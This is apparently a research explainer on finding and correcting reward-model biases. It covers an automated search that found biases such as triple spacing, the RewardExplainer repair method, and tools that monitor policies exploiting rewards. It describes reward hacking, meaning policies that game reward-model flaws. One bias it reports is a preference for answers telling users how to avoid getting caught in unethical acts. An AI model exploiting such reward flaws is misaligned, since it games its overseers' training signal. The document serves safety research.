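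Measuring many features also produces false alarms. If a team tests ten independent features at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real substitution. A team can reduce false alarms by using new prompts to remeasure any feature that seems to have changed.

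Averages can also hide a change. Suppose a policy's stated confidence is 70% on hard questions and 90% on easy ones, and training reverses these figures. With equal numbers of each, average confidence stays at 80%, but the policy is now more confident on the questions it gets wrong more often. The GRPO experiment shows a milder version. Average confidence rose by only 4 points, but confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were right. Teams should check confidence against correctness and compare features across types of prompt.

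Even a thorough test covers only the features on its list. Lamparth and colleagues write that a good result certifies "no substitution within the measured panel", so the policy may still have moved towards something that nobody measured. Correcting more features at once doesn't remove this limit, because the pressure can still move to a feature outside the set.

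## Searching automatically for biases nobody anticipated

A language model can suggest hundreds of biases that nobody would think to put on a checklist, and a program can test each one on the reward model. Wang and colleagues built such a search in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* and ran it on Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. Among other biases, they found that the model often prefers answers with three spaces between words.

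### Proposing, testing and mutating candidates

The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging, workplace emails and requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models write prompts for each. They searched each topic separately because a bias may exist in only one kind of conversation. For a single topic, the search works as follows:

1. Six open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
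2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt and suggests features that go with low scores. The program has reversed the scores, so these features really go with high ones. The reversal encourages the model to suggest undesirable features.
3. The program groups similar suggestions and keeps 64 candidates.
4. GPT-5 mini adds each candidate feature to existing answers, which gives counterfactual pairs. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
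5. The program keeps the 16 most promising candidates, and a language model writes four variations of each. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat.

The search tests 64 candidates in the first round and 64 new variations in each of the next four, for a total of 320. The final ten are validated on new prompts, with rewriters from three companies instead of one.

A promising candidate raises the reward model's score but has a low judge win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature. The program first drops some of the candidates that do worst on either measure, then favours those on the Pareto frontier, where no other candidate does better on both.

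### From a typo to triple spaces

The triple-space bias took four steps, each a variation on the one before.

| Step | Feature | Change in reward model score | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

This line of candidates began with a typo in one of the sampled answers. The reward model penalised typos and doubled words, so neither was a bias. They probably survived because the judge penalised few other candidates more heavily. Discarding every feature the reward model penalised would have ended the line at the first step.

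The figures are noisy because each comes from a batch of 16 or 32 prompts. On the final test set, triple spaces raised the score by an average of 1.16 points across the three rewriters, and the judge win rate was 2%.

The effect also depends heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised scores by 2.37 points for conspiracy theories and lowered them by 3.68 for workplace emails. They raised the average score in 13 of the 20 topics, but the average change across all 20 was only 0.07 points. An audit with an equal mix of these topics would have found almost no effect.

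### Seventeen candidates and ten confirmed biases

The search tested 6,400 candidates. After validation and a manual check for duplicates and harmless features, 17 remained, from 7 of the 20 topics. The researchers then measured these 17 on prompts the search had never used. A feature passed if it showed a statistically significant effect on both the reward model and the judge with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten features from five topics passed.

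| Topic | Confirmed bias | Change in score | Judge win rate | Share of sampled answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official, without a source | +1.21 | 13% | 1.6% |
| The model's consciousness | Explains terms in brackets | +1.72 | 34% | 5.5% |
| | Claims to learn continuously | +0.79 | 12% | 10.2% |
| Political opinions | Opens by claiming to be objective | +1.27 | 39% | 0.4% |
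| | Triple spaces | +1.16 | 2% | 0.0% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | +0.56 | 22% | 33.1% |
| | Suggests a mental health professional | +2.82 | 21% | 6.0% |
| | Encourages gathering more evidence | +1.21 | 33% | 16.5% |
| Unethical requests | Adds steps for reporting the behaviour | +1.47 | 20% | 0.0% |
| | Describes mistakes that get people caught | +1.19 | 34% | 5.5% |

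(The scores and win rates are simple averages over the three rewriters.)

Some of these biases are plainly harmful. In one pair, a user asks how to sneak into a concert. One answer refuses, while the rewritten version refuses and then lists the behaviour that gets people caught. Other biases are debatable. The largest in the table is suggesting that the user see a professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, which some readers would welcome.

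A confirmed description may also cover only part of a broader bias. After the search found the unsourced quotations, the researchers tested a broader feature they had written by hand: specific false details about the made-up event. This feature raised scores by 2.52 points, with a judge win rate of 16%.

One of the seven failures was ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" The phrase raised the answer's score by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, but it did not count because the judge rated the answers no better or worse with it. The search finds features that make answers worse, so it leaves out many that have no effect on quality. A preference for a useless phrase is still a bias, and a policy could learn to add the phrase to every answer.

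Another candidate, writing TikTok ideas as long paragraphs instead of short bullet points, raised the score by 6.37 points when GPT-5 mini rewrote the answers, but by only 0.27 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.99 with Grok 4.1 Fast. Averaged over all 17 candidates, the effect was 2.03 points with GPT-5 mini, 1.31 with Claude and 0.80 with Grok. GPT-5 mini may make stronger edits. But it was also the only rewriter used during the search, so the search would have favoured any feature for which GPT-5 mini's rewrites happened to improve the answer in some other way.

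### Features too rare to notice

To test what the search misses, Wang and colleagues injected biases toward three features: openings such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. For each bias, they added a bonus to the reward model's score for answers with the feature. A second copy of the reward model replaced the judge and had a penalty for the feature instead. They added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them, then checked whether the language model in step 2 suggested the feature.

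It could do so even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. How often the feature appeared in the sampled answers mattered more. It succeeded most often when many of the answers had the feature and many did not, and it often missed features that were rare in the samples.

The test provides little evidence about strange biases, because openings, headers and lists are what a language model would suggest if asked to describe an answer's style. The researchers infer that the model does not strictly follow the scores. Each success rate also comes from only ten trials, so a measured rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about 24% to 76%.

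The test covers only the first suggestions, and mutation can produce features that no sampled answer contains. Five of the 17 candidates, including triple spaces, appeared in 0.0% of the sampled answers. In a separate comparison, the researchers tested 320 candidates per topic in one, three or five rounds. Five rounds gave the best results and one round the worst, though they ran each version only once.

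A developer could improve the first step by adding answers from policies trained with the reward model. For example, the search would probably miss a bias toward mentioning goblins, like the one OpenAI traced to its "Nerdy" personality, because few answers from six unrelated models would mention them. Goblins would be much easier to notice in the outputs of a policy that had started to exploit the bias.

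### Searching the original and the debiased model

Biases that nobody knew about while designing a method make good held-out tests of it. A team can use a search to find them once the method is final:

1. Freeze the debiased reward model, so that nothing the search finds can influence it.
2. Search both the original and the debiased model with equal effort. Use the same topics, sampled answers, language models and number of candidates, and repeat each search several times.
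3. Combine the candidates from both searches into one list.
4. Measure every feature on the list in both reward models, on new prompts and preferably with new rewriters.
5. Divide each score difference by the standard deviation of that model's scores, since debiasing can change their scale, and compare the two models.

It would be cheaper to search only the original and check whether its biases have shrunk. But debiasing can create new biases or strengthen old ones, much as a length penalty in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues left a policy more overconfident. An invented example shows how much a one-sided search could miss:

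| Bias | Search that found it | Size in original | Size in debiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces | Original | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Unsourced quotations | Original | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Explanations in brackets | Both | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| One-line answers | Debiased | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Stock warnings | Debiased | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The total for the three biases from the original's search falls from 3.8 to 1.8, a 53% reduction. The total for all five biases falls only from 4.1 to 4.0, so the method has mostly replaced some biases with others.

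A one-sided search would also favour the debiased model even if debiasing had done nothing. The search picks features because their effects are unusually large in the original model. If the team retrained that model with another random seed and no debiasing, many of those effects would be smaller, just because they were extreme in the original. The team should therefore also measure the effects of the listed features in a control model, trained on the same amount of data without the debiasing signal.

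The number of biases found is a weaker measure than their sizes. If searches find ten biases in one model and five in another, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time, assuming the finds are independent and the models are equally biased. Results also vary from run to run. In the comparison of one, three and five rounds, no version reported a bias on the topic of political opinions, where the main search had found one involving triple spaces.

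If the search finds no biases in the debiased model, the model may have few biases or the search may be weak. To find out which, the team can modify a copy of the model to score a few unusual features slightly higher, then check whether the search finds them.

### Finding biases and training against them

*RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, also uses the biases it finds to repair the reward model. It trains a language model to explain why one response scored higher than another, rather than searching anew each time. This explainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. The system then tests the explainer's own explanations by adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation succeeds if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it, and DPO trains the explainer to prefer successful explanations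 to failed ones.

For the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the trained explainer's statements passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. If the edits moved the score up or down at random, about 25% of statements would pass both.

The researchers looked for biases in RM-Mistral by generating explanations for 50 response pairs. They kept those that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 merged and filtered the results into six biases. The evidence for these biases is thin, because if the reward model disagreed with people on a quarter of the pairs, all six would come from about a dozen pairs. A disagreement also shows only that the reward model picked the worse response, not that the named feature made it worse.

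For each bias, GPT-4o added the feature to 500 rejected responses from ordinary preference data and checked that the chosen response was still better. Of the 3,000 pairs for RM-Mistral, 775 passed the filters. The researchers fine-tuned the reward model on these 775 pairs and an equal number of ordinary ones. For the control, they used the same total number of pairs, all ordinary.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary data only | With targeted data |
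|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of each gain. The targeted pairs added 3.1 points for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork. On JudgeBiasBench, they added 5.3, 4.4 and 0.3 points.

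### How new were the test biases?

Neither benchmark supplied training pairs, but both contain features close to those the explainer found. This comparison goes by their descriptions:

| Found in RM-Mistral | Closest pattern in RewardHackBench | Closest type in JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | – | Length |
| Polished, prestigious style | Legalese padding | Concreteness (technical terms) |
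| Repeating the user's context | User-aligned reasoning, in part | Sycophancy, in part |
| Broadening the scope | – | Length, in part |
| Assertive wording | Hedge stripping | Assertiveness |
| Quantified uncertainty | – | Concreteness (added numbers) |

About three of the 13 patterns in Liu and colleagues' RewardHackBench have a counterpart among the six, as do four of the nine types that apply to reward models in Zhou and colleagues' JudgeBiasBench. For the two reward models with clear gains, the targeted data helped more on JudgeBiasBench, as one would expect if overlap explains part of the result. But *RewardExplainer* gives only an overall score for JudgeBiasBench. Separate results for gender, race and attractive formatting, which have no counterpart among the six, would show how much of the gain transferred.

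The category results for RewardHackBench don't closely follow the overlap. The targeted pairs had their largest advantage over ordinary data in the sycophancy category, which includes hedge stripping, with an average gain of 4.4 points across the three reward models. They made almost no difference to surface mimicry, which includes legalese padding. Broken reasoning and off-topic answers, which have no clear counterpart in the targeted pairs, gained about 3 points each. These two gains are the best sign of transfer in the experiment, but a 5-point gain in broken reasoning is only seven of 140 pairs.

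The explainer also had some help finding its six biases. Roughly a fifth of its training data came from two collections built around known biases: the set by Bharadwaj and colleagues, and PreferenceHack, from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), in which GPT-4o mini makes incorrect answers longer, more structured or more positive. The prompt for the first training stage lists possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, "prestige language" and confidence. Three of the six biases it found closely match these. Two of the researchers, Shuang Liu and Mengnan Du, had also worked on RewardHackBench, so the team already knew its patterns.

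The researchers tested the repaired reward models only on benchmarks. They did not train a policy with these models or run the explainer on them again, so new biases could have gone unnoticed. As in bias-aware training, the unwanted features appear only in rejected responses, so a reward model could learn to penalise both assertive wording and stated uncertainty.

### Looking inside the reward model and watching it in use

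Other discovery tools start from the reward model's internal features instead of descriptions of text. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into many separate features, which people can then try to interpret. The 2024 paper *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find features that strongly affect the reward. Wang and colleagues also tried this approach and found it less fruitful than their search, but still think it is promising.

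*IR³* (2026) takes examples in which a policy has exploited the reward, calculates how much each internal feature adds to the reward on them, and flags features that add at least two standard deviations more than is typical. This can reveal what drove an exploit, but only after someone has noticed it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) monitors the reward model's internal representations while a policy trains, and turns signs of exploitation into a signal that can correct the training.

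*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) searches exhaustively over tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Because the search covers every token, it doesn't depend on researchers guessing which ones matter. However, no single token would reveal a bias like triple spacing, which depends on a pattern across a whole answer.

### A judge can share the bias

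The evolutionary search can find only biases on which the judge and the reward model disagree. On PreferenceHack, GPT-4o chose the correct answer only 3.9% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer. With GPT-4o as the judge, the search would probably miss a bias toward longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have other biases that the search would miss for the same reason. Adding a second judge from another company would help, as would having humans rate the final candidates, but judges trained on similar data may share the same preferences.

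The judge is also the main expense. For this reason, Wang and colleagues limited their experiments to one family of reward models, and the program sends the judge only the candidates that pass the reward model filter. Searching two reward models three times each, over all 20 topics, would require testing 38,400 candidates. A team with less money could search fewer topics, as long as it chose them before seeing any results.

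### Biases that a policy may never reach

A bias in the reward model may never affect users if the policy rarely writes the feature, as is probably the case with triple spaces. Of the ten confirmed biases, praise for vigilance had the smallest effect on scores, but a third of the sampled answers to conspiracy theories already contained it, so a policy could start exploiting it almost immediately.

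Developers can decide which biases to examine first by checking how often each feature appears in sampled answers, but a low share doesn't make a bias safe. In experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, self-praise was the slowest to appear of the planted biases that spread, and it did the most damage. They distinguish how easily a policy discovers a bias from how far it can exploit the bias afterwards, and the share in sampled answers is a guide only to how easily the policy discovers it.

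### When a held-out bias expires

A discovered bias is no longer held out once anyone trains on it or adjusts a method after seeing results on it. Training against a bias towards triple spaces may also mean that related biases, such as one towards double spaces, no longer count as held out.

Publishing a bias gradually makes it less useful as a withheld test. Designers of later methods can now read about triple spaces, and the language models that will write their training data may be trained on text about them. A team should record when it found each bias and who knew about it, so that readers can tell which versions of a method the bias can still test.

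Wang and colleagues hope that audits like theirs will become routine. Developers will want to fix the biases they find, which conflicts with keeping some for testing. One compromise is to group the biases into families, train against half of the families, and have someone outside the team withhold the rest until the method is final. With only ten biases, each half would be too small for a precise estimate. After the test, the developer can train against the withheld half too, but then has to search for new biases before testing the next version.
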